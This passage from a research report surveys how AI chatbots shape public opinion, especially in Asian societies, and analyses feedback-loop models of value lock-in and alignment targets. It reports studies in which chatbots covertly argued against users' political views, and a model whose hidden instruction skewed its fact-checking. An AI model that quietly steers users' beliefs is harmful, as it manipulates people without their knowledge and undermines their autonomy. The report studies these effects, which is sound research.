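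DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether people resist a model they are told is biased. They had GPT-4.1 correct mistaken economic beliefs held by 2,144 Americans. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party made the correction 28 percent less effective, whereas Williams-Ceci's warnings had no effect. The wording may explain the difference, since people who are told that a model opposes their own party have a reason to argue back.

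The apparent source of a model may matter even less. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants discussed a controversial topic with GPT-4o, which was presented under an invented name as either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. The model was equally persuasive under both names. This matters in Asia, where people can choose between American and Chinese assistants.

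### Experiments in Asia

The best-known experiment with Asian participants measured their writing rather than their opinions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indians and Americans wrote about cultural practices and values, some with a model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and moved the Indians' writing toward Western patterns. According to the summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Indian writers described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

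An Indian who accepts a writing assistant's suggestion to describe Diwali as a foreigner would may not change their own view of the festival. In Jakesch's experiment, the assistant shifted what people wrote by 0.5 standard deviations, but shifted the opinions they later reported by only about 0.2. If the ratio were the same in India, the change in opinion would be much smaller than the change in style, and would be hard to detect in an experiment with 118 participants.

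*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment in Japan in which 480 people from a crowdsourcing site talked with two AI agents. One encouraged the participant to do something, and the other, called Yuu, raised objections. As the title indicates, people tended to follow when Yuu gave in. This is an example of conformity to a machine, but persuading someone to take up an activity is very different from changing their view of divorce.

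Few experiments anywhere deal with religion, gender or the family. *When Stereotypes GTG*, which examines gender stereotypes in suggested text, cites earlier research in which exposure to counter-examples reduced people's implicit biases only briefly, whereas weaker attitudes responded better to evidence. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses Spanish statements from Google's autocomplete, such as "men suppress their feelings", to test whether people agree more or less when they learn that a statement may come from AI. This measures their reaction to the label rather than a change in their views on gender.

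The effects found in Britain and America may not carry over to Asian views on subjects such as religion and gender. Hackenburg's team chose its first issues partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to move either way. In countries such as Indonesia, where nearly everyone already calls religion very important, a model could only push opinion down. People also seldom think about many British policy questions, while their religion ties them to relatives, festivals and funerals. Views on gender were among the most settled that Kiley and Vaisey examined in the American panels.

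Language is another obstacle to applying the British results to Asia. The participants were fluent in English, the language with the most training text. If models persuade by presenting facts, a model with fewer facts about life in Thailand or Bengal should be less convincing to people there or make more mistakes.

In the 2018 Taiwanese survey experiment, however, mentioning just one of the opponents' claims lowered support for same-sex marriage, with no AI involved. Views on family and sexuality in Asia can therefore be easy to change during a campaign, though the drop may have lasted no longer than the interview.

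*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) is the experiment closest to the subject of outdated models. Some participants talked with a model trained only on text written up to 1930, and others with a modern one. As with Kocur's Polish models, the surviving text over-represents people who wrote and published, so the model doesn't reflect what people in 1930 believed. Participants also knew they were talking with a historical model. Someone who asks a current assistant about Korean families isn't told that its information is dated, and because that information is a few years old rather than a century old, its age is much harder to notice.

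### From one conversation to a whole society

A rough calculation shows how large the effect on public opinion could be:

change in average opinion = effect per exposed person × share of adults exposed on that topic × share of the effect that lasts

The second number is the hardest to find. Microsoft estimated that about 31 percent of working-age people in South Korea and 61 percent in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Those figures count every use, so they set only an upper limit for any one topic. The nearest figure for a single topic comes from the United States, where a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters, found that 15 percent were likely to use a chatbot to learn about election candidates, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election* (2026).

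The middle case below uses the average British effect and the American exposure figure, which would mean that about half of South Korea's users discussed the topic. The low case uses the American election effect and an assumption that one in six users discussed it. The high case uses the effect of the most persuasive unmodified model that Hackenburg's team tested and an assumption that every Korean user discussed the topic with that model.

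| Case | Effect per person (points) | Adults exposed | Share that lasts | Change in average opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5 | 5% | 25% | 0.03 |
| Middle | 9.4 | 15% | 40% | 0.6 |
| High | 11.8 | 31% | 42% | 1.5 |

This report's calculation assumes that each exposed person has one persuasive conversation about the topic a year, that all the conversations push opinion the same way, and that any effect remaining after a month lasts for the rest of the year. It also assumes that one point on a scale of agreement equals one percentage point of public support. This is only roughly true, because a person can move from 20 to 30 on the scale and still be opposed.

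Many of the attitudes in earlier sections change by 0.5 to 1.5 points per year without AI. The middle case is at the lower end of that range and the high case is at the top. At Singapore's level of use, the high case would give about 3 points. If models pushed against a trend of 0.9 points per year, such as the decline of religion in the Korean census, the middle case would cancel more than half a year's change. The low case would be too small for any poll to detect.

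The middle case is probably too high for ordinary use because it uses the effect of a model instructed to persuade. If the effect is 2.5 points and everything else is unchanged, the result is 0.15 points, or between a tenth and a third of the natural change.

Conversations that pushed in opposite directions would also shrink the estimate. If 60 percent pushed one way and 40 percent the other, the middle case would fall to a fifth of its size, about 0.1 points. The estimate depends just as heavily on what happens after the first month. If the effect kept shrinking to 40 percent of its size each month, about 6 percent would remain after three months, and the middle case would fall to 0.09 points.

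A natural trend also accumulates, so at 0.9 points per year, opinion moves 4.5 points in five years. A single conversation has a one-time effect that then fades or holds, so models could match the trend only if people kept having new conversations and each added to the effect. Whether that happens depends on how models and their users affect one another over years, which the next section covers.

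### Why the effect may be smaller outside experiments

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part for money. In Lin's experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this might make some people more resistant, but it also means that everyone in the sample was willing to read the arguments. Outside a survey, a person who dislikes an answer can close the app. Hackenburg's team considers this the most important limit on its findings, because the most persuasive conversations were long and full of facts, the kind people are least likely to seek out.

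Experiments also remove competing messages, since a participant hears one side for nine minutes and nobody argues back. A Korean who asks a chatbot about same-sex marriage will also hear from parents, friends, a pastor or a favorite YouTube channel, and most of these influences will still be there the following week. This is one likely reason the effects fade.

The experiments could instead underestimate the effect, because nearly all of them give people only one exposure. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content shifted people's opinions by increasing amounts. It used simulated search results, tweets and answers from a voice assistant, and one of its experiments was about the choice between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. If chatbots work the same way, a weak slant that someone meets every day could matter more than a single strong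 argument.

The other evidence comes from everyday use of a different technology, social media feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed spent more time engaging with posts and moved toward more conservative positions. An earlier experiment that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effect. Commercial systems can therefore change opinions in daily life, but results from one platform are a poor guide to other platforms and an even poorer guide to chatbots.

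An equivalent experiment with chatbots would have to assign some people to use them for months and others not to. The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive* describes a six-month study of this kind. It sets out two opposing predictions: that regular use makes people more moderate, because models give balanced answers, or more extreme, because models tend to agree with the user. It argues that neither prediction has been adequately tested in everyday use.

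## What happens when models and opinions shape each other

The effect of one conversation fades, but people keep talking with AI models. What people write and how they rate a model's answers help train the next model, which the same people then use. Some researchers predict that this loop will hold opinion back by returning people's past views to them, while others predict that it will push opinion in new directions. Both predictions rest mainly on mathematical models, because chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years.

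### A user, an assistant and a moving target

The most explicit model of opinion being held back comes from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. Three things change over time:

- the environment (E), meaning the values that would serve a person best under current conditions
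- the user's own values (V)
- the assistant's picture of those values (M)

Each is a point in a space with 60 dimensions, but a single scale, such as how acceptable divorce is, is enough to follow the argument. In every step, the simulation applies two rules:

new M = M + λ × (V − M)

new V = V + w × (E − V) + α × (M − V) + social influence + random variation

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns about its user (0.1 by default), w is how fast the user learns from experience (0.05 by default), and α is how strongly the assistant influences the user (0.1 by default). In each step, the assistant's picture of the user moves a tenth of the way toward the user's values. The user moves a twentieth of the way toward the environment and a tenth of the way toward the assistant's picture. Social influence, which pulls people toward the average of their contacts, cancels out in the population average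 when everyone faces the same environment, so the calculations below leave it out.

Suppose the environment moves one unit per step. Eventually the user and the assistant follow at the same speed, each some distance behind. The assistant's picture of the user closes a tenth of its gap to the user in each step, so it must be ten units behind to move one unit per step. It also pulls the user back by a tenth of that gap, or one unit per step. For the user to still advance one unit, learning must move them forward two. Learning closes a twentieth of the user's gap to the environment in each step, so that gap must be 40 units.

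The user's values are therefore where the environment was 40 steps earlier, and the assistant's picture is 50 steps behind. Without an assistant, learning would have to supply only one unit, and the user would trail by 20 steps. In general:

user's lag in steps = (1 + α ÷ λ) ÷ w

The paper doesn't say how long a step is, so the doubling is more informative than the number 40. The doubling depends on the assumed influence of 0.1, which looks high. In Hackenburg's British experiments, a conversation with a model told to persuade moved people 9.4 points on average. That would take someone in the middle of a 100-point scale nearly a fifth of the way to full agreement, or about 8 percent of the way if 40 percent of the change lasts. An influence of 0.1 is therefore like having slightly more than one such conversation in every step.

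Everyday influence seems to be much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The effect was probably small partly because few users ever raise any particular political topic. If the assistant's influence were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the user in the DeepMind model would trail by 22 steps, only two more than without an assistant.

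### If the assistant never updates

The assistant in this model keeps learning about its user, but a commercial model's weights stay fixed until the next release, which corresponds to λ = 0. The formula then divides by zero, but the update rules still give an answer. The derivation is this report's own.

Let the environment move one unit per step and the user move at a steady speed u. In each step, the gap between the environment and the user grows by 1 − u, so the forward pull of learning grows by w × (1 − u). The user also moves u further from the frozen assistant, so the backward pull grows by α × u. The user's speed is steady only if the two are equal:

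w × (1 − u) = α × u, which gives u = w ÷ (α + w)

With the default parameters, u is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third, so the user's values move at a third of the environment's speed and the lag never stops growing. If all three start at the same point, the user is about 69 steps behind after 100 steps and 136 behind after 200.

| Case | Influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
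| No assistant | 0 | – | 20 steps |
| Weak influence | 0.01 | 0.1 | 22 steps |
| Default values | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| Strong influence | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 steps |
| Slow-learning assistant | 0.1 | 0.02 | 120 steps |
| Frozen assistant, weak influence | 0.01 | 0 | Grows by 1 step every 6 steps |
| Frozen assistant, default influence | 0.1 | 0 | Grows by 2 steps every 3 steps |

Real assistants fall between the frozen and updating cases. Developers replace most models within a year or two, and a model with fixed weights can still change during a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety.

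If the assistant always reflects its user's values from a fixed number of steps ago, the lag is (1 + α × that number) ÷ w. If a step is a month and the influence is weak (α = 0.01), an assistant that is 12 months out of date gives a lag of 22 months, compared with 20 with no assistant. One that is eight years out of date, the middle case in the earlier estimate, gives 39 months. So a very out-of-date assistant could matter even if each conversation has little effect.

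Tomašev and colleagues come closest to the frozen case in an extension of their model where every assistant also moves toward a fixed set of values chosen by its developer. They consider two groups whose circumstances call for opposite values, +1 and −1, while the developer's values are at 0. Suppose the assistants give the developer's values as much weight as their users' and the groups don't influence each other. With the default settings, the groups then end up at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as their circumstances call for. The equivalent in Asia would be people in Taiwan and Indonesia becoming more alike without talking to one another, because they use the same few assistants.

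### Why stronger influence always costs

Tomašev and colleagues score how well a person's values fit the environment and combine that score with one for the assistant, which acts on the person's behalf. They prove that when the environment moves steadily, any increase in a fixed level of influence lowers the combined score, so the best fixed level is zero.

The proof works because the gap between the user and the assistant doesn't depend on the strength of the influence, α. At the default settings, the gap is ten steps whether α is 0.01 or 0.4. In the model, people rely on an assistant according to how well it matches their own values, so they have no reason to use it less as both fall further behind. The paper calls this a trust trap.

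The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If the environment drifted in one direction at the paper's default speed, the combined score (where 1 is a perfect fit) would be about 0.980, compared with 0.997 for a person without an assistant. Sudden changes do more damage. In one simulation of an extreme shock, people recovered quickly under an influence of 0.1 but stayed far from the new environment under an influence of 0.5.

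The result depends partly on two assumptions. The first is that everyone has an assistant, whereas Microsoft estimated that about 31 percent of working-age people in South Korea did in late 2025. The second is that the environment represents the best values to have, so falling behind it is always a loss. In Taiwan, support for same-sex marriage fell between 2012 and 2018 and then recovered. An assistant that reflected 2012 attitudes would have slowed the fall, and the model would have counted that as harm. The researchers acknowledge that some changes are harmful and that an assistant with older values could then protect people.

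The third assumption is that the assistant has learned only from its user's past views, so it can only pull the user back toward them. This doesn't hold for a general-purpose model, which has learned from the writing of millions of other people. If a user is more conservative than most of their society, even a model that is five years out of date may still express views less conservative than the user's.

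Another extension lets the environment respond to people's opinions, as laws and institutions partly do. When users change more slowly, the environment does too, which the paper calls double stagnation. If institutions close a twentieth of their gap to average opinion in each step, the whole system moves at half its original speed when there are no assistants, and at a third of it with the default assistants. Institutions can also change before opinion does. Taiwan's legislature legalized same-sex marriage six months after voters rejected it in the referendum, and support rose afterwards.

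### How double counting could lock in a belief

Value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change, is a more extreme outcome than slower change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loop between people and models could cause it through double counting. A person tells a model what they believe, and the model's developer treats this as evidence. When the model later repeats the belief, the person takes it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The model then learns from that greater confidence.

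Their mathematical version has one model and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps receiving new but imprecise measurements of it. The model gives each person's belief a weight λ1, and each person gives the model's belief a weight λ2. (These have nothing to do with the λ in the DeepMind model.) A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

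the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer, and if the product is 1 or less, it eventually finds the right one.

If 100 people each give the model a weight of 0.12, and the model gives each of them the same weight, the product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44. Every round trip between the people and the model multiplies the weight of old beliefs by 1.44, so after ten round trips an early error counts 38 times as much as it did at first. New measurements arrive at a constant rate, so they can't offset this growth. With weights of 0.08, the product is 0.64, and after ten round trips the error has about 1 percent of its original weight.

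Having a hundred million users does not necessarily make lock-in unavoidable, although even a tiny weight per person would pass the threshold at that scale. The paper notes that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and the same probably applies to training. If a developer averages its users' opinions, each person's weight is 1 ÷ (N − 1) and the condition becomes λ2 > 1. People would then have to trust the model more than themselves for lock-in to occur, which is a much stronger requirement.

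The theorem is about facts. It assumes there is a true number that people can measure, and lock-in means settling on the wrong one. The share of Koreans with a religion is such a number, but the question of whether two women should be allowed to marry may have no true answer. The mechanism, in which people become more certain and more alike without learning anything new, still applies to values.

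The team also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. Each had a written opinion on a contested question from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, another copy of the model summarized all the opinions, and the artificial people updated their views as if consulting an expert. After 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four questions had gathered near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. But copies of one model may agree far more readily than people do, and the simulation included no new events that could change their opinions.

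In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed double counting by training two small models to use information about each report's source, so that a claim repeated eight times counted as one. This reduced the drift in the models' confidence by about 90 percent compared with ordinary training. The method needs a record of each report's origin, but opinions on the web rarely come with one.

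### What a year of chats shows

Qiu's team searched WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models on a free website, for early signs of lock-in. They extracted the concepts that people mentioned and kept the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with narrow topics inside broader ones. Two random concepts count as diverse if the narrowest topic containing both is very broad.

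If the loop narrows people's ideas, the diversity of value-related concepts should fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. Across six measures of diversity, the GPT-3.5-turbo group showed a significant rise on three and a significant fall on two.

The second test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions return users' own ideas to them, diversity should start to fall faster on those dates. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches the team could test, though the result for the last one, a GPT-3.5-turbo update, depended on the measure used.

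A change in the trend could also mean that a new version attracted different users, so the team followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. Diversity fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. On the main measure, chance alone would produce an effect at least as large about 7 percent of the time. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

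Later work gives more reason for caution. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger edition of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat over-represents very active, skilled users and contains many automated requests, though Qiu's team had removed many of these. Individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months. Changes across the whole group were about three times as large and came mostly from new users who differed from earlier ones. Qiu's strongest results are trends in a whole group, so they are weak evidence that anyone's thinking narrowed.

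Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions, then began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This finding is about phrasing rather than subject matter, so it doesn't contradict Qiu's result, but it shows that a new model can also make people's messages more varied.

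### Models that push opinion somewhere new

The rival prediction is based on people using AI to write to one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the meaning. The edits still shifted the posts' stances in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favorable to feminism, gun control and every other topic tested except atheism. Models from different companies had similar biases.

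The models' stated opinions only moderately predicted how they edited posts. When asked directly, the models expressed a positive view of atheism, but they tended to shift posts against it when editing. Testing a model with survey questions could therefore fail to show which way it shifts people's writing. All the posts were in English, so the result may not hold for Korean or Indonesian posts about religion.

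The team then modeled a social network in which everyone keeps some attachment to their original opinion and otherwise follows the posts they read. The AI pulls each post part of the way toward a neutral point, the opinion it leaves unchanged. If all users are equally stubborn and influence is mutual, then:

total shift = one-off push × (1 − s) ÷ (s + (1 − s) × (1 − m))

Here s is the weight people give their original opinion, and m is the share of a post's opinion that remains after editing. Suppose average support is 50, the neutral point is 70, and editing moves each post a tenth of the way toward it, so m is 0.9. The one-off push is 2 points. Average opinion eventually shifts by 3.8 points if s is 0.3, and by 9.5 if s is 0.1. In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with 60 percent of users editing their posts with AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off push.

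These results assume that edited posts persuade readers as much as unedited ones and that people use the tool for every post on the topic. LinkedIn, one of the team's main examples, has since withdrawn its editing feature.

A company can also choose which way its model leans. The team reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok to add context, and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the writer's side much more often when the post opposed abortion rights. Most of this bias came from one instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives".

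*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) argues that if people choose assistants that match their politics, models could move away from one another rather than in a common direction.

### Traces in speech and writing

The clearest large-scale evidence so far that AI models influence people is in the words people use. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured which words ChatGPT favored when it edited human writing, then tracked those words in 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted English podcasts. They compared each word with a combination of others that ChatGPT didn't favor and that had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022.

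In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44 percent above its comparison level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15 percent below that level. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their comparison levels. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most, 28 rose, though only 13 of the increases were large enough to be credible.

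The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 3 percent of participants had noticed the pattern.

These traces fit the second prediction better than the first, because ChatGPT didn't reproduce the vocabulary of its training text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the training text doesn't explain the overused words and that learning from human ratings probably does. Post-training can therefore give a model preferences that differ from those of any past public, and people can adopt those preferences. But changing a word is much easier than leaving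 a religion, which a person's family may oppose, and even the use of "delve" declined once people noticed it.

Language models have left larger traces in writing, but these are weaker evidence of influence because a person can paste in a model's text without absorbing any of it. The same review cites estimates that people used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and that models had modified 22 percent of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. Most of this evidence comes from English text, although *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) extends the search to news writing in other languages.

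Evidence that opinions themselves are becoming more alike is weaker. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws its author's earlier finding that conservatives' comments had become more uniform after ChatGPT's release, because the original measure was affected by comment length. A better measure, applied to six million comments, showed no such increase in uniformity, and the two political camps had finished converging before ChatGPT appeared. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) finds the same flaw in a common way of comparing texts, so other reports of growing uniformity may need rechecking.

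Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They had 200 American adults think through other people's dilemmas, some with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and others with a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots were told not to recommend anything. People who talked with any of the three chatbots shifted their priorities somewhat toward personal interests, especially achievement and power, relative to social concerns, compared with those who read the text. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, and participants' values didn't become more alike.

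### Telling the two predictions apart

Both predictions can hold for the same model at different times, depending on whether its position is ahead of society's or behind it. Suppose the environment's support for some change starts at 50 percent and rises by one point a year, while a frozen assistant stays at 60. With an influence of 0.01 and human learning of 0.05, and ignoring the time people need to adjust, average opinion would start at 51.7 percent, slightly ahead of the environment. After ten years the environment would also be at 60, so the assistant would have no effect. After 20 years, with the environment at 70, the assistant would hold average opinion back to 68.3 percent.

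Surveys can distinguish the effect of an outdated model from that of a model with a political leaning only where opinion is moving in the direction of that leaning. In South Korea, support for same-sex marriage has fallen slightly since 2021, so a model that reflected 2021 opinion and a liberal-leaning model would both push support up. In Taiwan, where support has been rising, an outdated model would slow the rise, while a liberal one would speed it up until opinion passed the model's position.

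Support for same-sex marriage in Taiwan has been nearly flat since 2024. This fits the first prediction, but a natural ceiling or fading attention to the issue could also explain it. A panel study that asked the same Taiwanese adults each year about same-sex marriage and their chatbot use could help distinguish these explanations.

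## Which opinions a model should follow, and how it can be kept current

Before correcting an outdated model, a developer has to decide what it should match. If a user asks for a description of public opinion, an outdated answer is an error, and the model should match the latest survey. An outdated answer is also an error when researchers use the model in place of survey respondents, because they need current answers.

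Most requests don't ask for a survey figure. A man in Taichung might want help telling his father that he plans to marry another man. The assistant has to choose which arguments to offer, how to describe the father's objections and whether to suggest waiting. People disagree about whether the advice should follow what most Taiwanese think, what the son thinks or something else, but it still depends on facts about opinion. A model whose picture of Taiwan dates from 2018 may warn him that most of his relatives will disapprove, though disapproval is much less likely today.

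### What a model could aim for

The simplest option is for a model to follow whatever most people in a society currently think. Someone's values will shape an assistant's advice, and Indonesians have a better claim to decide what suits Indonesia than a few hundred employees of an American company. Pollsters can also measure majority opinion, so outsiders could check whether a model follows it.

Post-training resembles a vote among the people developers hire to compare answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that the usual method amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. They object to treating the result as the goal. If most raters don't notice a demeaning stereotype, they can outvote the few who do, and the model can learn to repeat it. The wording of the question matters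 too. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that isn't evidence about whether this wrongs the stories' authors.

Majorities can also be short-lived. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that people often compromise on their values temporarily and later return to them, so AI systems should reason about values over long periods. A model that followed the majority in each Taiwanese poll would have turned against same-sex marriage during the 2018 campaign and back in favor of it by 2020.

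A model could instead reflect the whole spread of opinion. This is the better target for describing a society because it includes minority views. In South Korea, for example, an average would hide how differently young women and young men see same-sex marriage. The spread is harder to use for advice, because each user gets one answer. An assistant that gave advice in proportion to Taiwanese opinion would encourage about seven in ten sons to marry and not the other three, regardless of their circumstances.

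Averaging over a wider population makes this worse. An average of Taiwanese and Egyptian views on marriage describes neither place, yet Liu and colleagues treat the average of all countries' answers as a plausible ideal because no model can match every country at once.

A model could also follow what people would want if they were better informed. People change their minds when they learn things, and few would want an assistant to help them act on a mistake. In the Taiwanese survey experiment, opponents' claims reduced support for same-sex marriage. If those claims were false, an assistant that followed informed opinion would ignore that drop.

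This works only when a change of view comes from learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values also drift, and that people deliberately take up new ways of life and adapt to circumstances that limit them. None of these changes makes the new values better informed than the old ones. Some of the Indian women who think a husband can be justified in hitting his wife may have adjusted to what they could expect from marriage, and more facts wouldn't settle which attitude is really theirs. Someone also has to guess what a better-informed person would think, and a model with a political leaning would probably produce a guess close to that leaning.

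Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, instead of trying to match anyone's preferences. The people the assistant affects should negotiate those standards. The paper suggests that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it informs the person without pretending that one option is best. It leaves room for the person's values to change, doesn't manipulate the person, and may refuse to help harm others. The main advantage is that people who disagree about marriage may still agree on how an assistant should treat someone who asks about it.

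People may not agree on the norms a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use the norms people would accept if they did negotiate. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own, and failing to agree would do little harm. Disagreement becomes dangerous when one group's system harms others, and in those cases the researchers hope the parties will at least settle on minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree more easily on rules than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

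The last argument is persuasive, but the appeal to hypothetical agreement is weak. In practice, the developer or the model itself will have to work out what Taiwan's churches and gay couples would have accepted. Real negotiation would need democratic bodies with authority over AI systems, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for but don't design.

The most ambitious target is moral progress itself. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn of value lock-in. Training text and human ratings contain the moral blind spots of the present, and a model that passes them on to millions of users could make them permanent. An assistant built in the 18th century to match the opinions of a slave-owning society, for example, could have helped preserve slavery. Past changes such as abolition corrected errors of this kind, so the team wants models to learn how moral views improve and to support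 the process.

Deciding which direction counts as progress is much harder. ProgressGym takes no position on this, but it scores a model by how close its values come to those of later centuries, which in effect assumes that later values are better. The historical text behind the scores runs from 1221 to 2022 and is 99.94 percent English, so it contains almost nothing about how moral views changed in Korea or Java.

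### Two societies that moved in opposite directions

Taiwan became much more supportive of same-sex marriage after 2018, while Chinese views of women's roles became more traditional between 2000 and 2010. Suppose the son in Taichung had asked for advice in 2018 and again in 2025, and a Chinese woman had been able to ask an assistant in 2000 and 2010 whether to give up her job after having a baby.

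In Taiwan, an assistant that followed the majority would have advised the son against marrying in 2018 and encouraged him in 2025. In China, one that followed men's answers would have favored staying at home in both years. Women's agreement with the traditional view rose too, so asking only women wouldn't have reversed the shift. Anyone who welcomes the Taiwanese result because it is democratic has to accept the Chinese one as well.

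By ProgressGym's standard, China's survey answers from 2010 count as moral progress over those from 2000 because they came later. If Chinese opinion has turned again since then, that judgment reverses, so it depends on the year in which the comparison ends. A developer could instead define equality between the sexes as progress whatever the surveys find. This is coherent, but the model would no longer be following public opinion.

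Informed opinion is no easier to apply. If the woman knew how leaving work would affect her later income and pension, she might choose differently, or she might still want to be at home.

Role-based norms lead to nearly the same answer in both countries and in every year. The assistant would ask what the user wants, explain the law and the likely consequences, describe how relatives might react, and leave the decision to the user. Critics can fairly object that treating the decision as the woman's own is an individualist view rather than a neutral one, and a family that makes such decisions together might reject it.

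An outdated model would be more traditional than its users in Taiwan, and in 2010 it would have been slightly more liberal than its users in China. Whether that makes its advice worse depends on which opinions it should follow. But if its answer to the Chinese woman had put the share of men who held the traditional view at 54 percent when it was 62 percent, the answer would have been wrong in every case.

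### Advising someone whose values will change

The same problem arises within one life. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how people should make a decision that is likely to change what they value. For example, someone who now prefers life without children may expect to love being a parent after adopting a child. Pettigrew, a philosopher, treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. The present self relies on its own beliefs about what will happen, but it averages how all the selves would value each outcome:

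value of an outcome = sum of (weight of each self × how highly that self values the outcome)

Suppose someone rates a childless life at 7 out of 10 now and would still rate it at 7 later. They rate life as a parent at 4 now but would rate it at 9 after adopting. If their present and future selves get equal weight, adopting scores 6.5, which is lower than the 7 for staying childless. Adopting scores higher only if the future self gets more than 60 percent of the weight.

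The answer therefore depends on the weights, which Pettigrew bases on how closely the selves are connected, for instance through shared memories and values, and on whether an earlier self made sacrifices that benefit the present one. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short version of the argument, concedes that this allows many different weightings. It also mentions emigration, which tends to move people's values toward those of their new country.

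An assistant that advises young people in Taiwan about religion would run into this problem. In the Taiwan Youth Project, clearly more students had a religion at about 22 than at 18. An assistant that considered only an 18-year-old's present views might help her break with a family temple she later wants to return to. An assistant that gave heavy weight to her predicted views would be steering her toward them based on an average that may not apply to her.

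Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, reviews other ways to decide. People could ask which values they would prefer to have, but that preference usually changes along with the values. They could also choose a plan and stick to it. Pettigrew objects that this would stop them from acting on new values, and doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control. The objection applies equally to a model whose weights stay fixed while its users' values change.

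Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are skeptical of averaging over selves because they see no clear way to set the weights and think the approach overlooks what makes someone a single person and not a series of moments. Applying it to a whole society would be harder still, because a developer would have to decide how much the views of the old, the young and people not yet born should count, and surveys can't reach the last group.

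### When opinion follows the model

If models pull users toward their own positions, as the feedback equations in the previous section assume, a developer who updates a model to match the latest survey is partly copying the model's previous version. Suppose support for a policy would have stayed at 50 percent without AI, but a popular assistant raised it to 53. The next survey finds 53 percent, and the developer trains the new version to match, unable to tell from the survey that three of those points came from the assistant.

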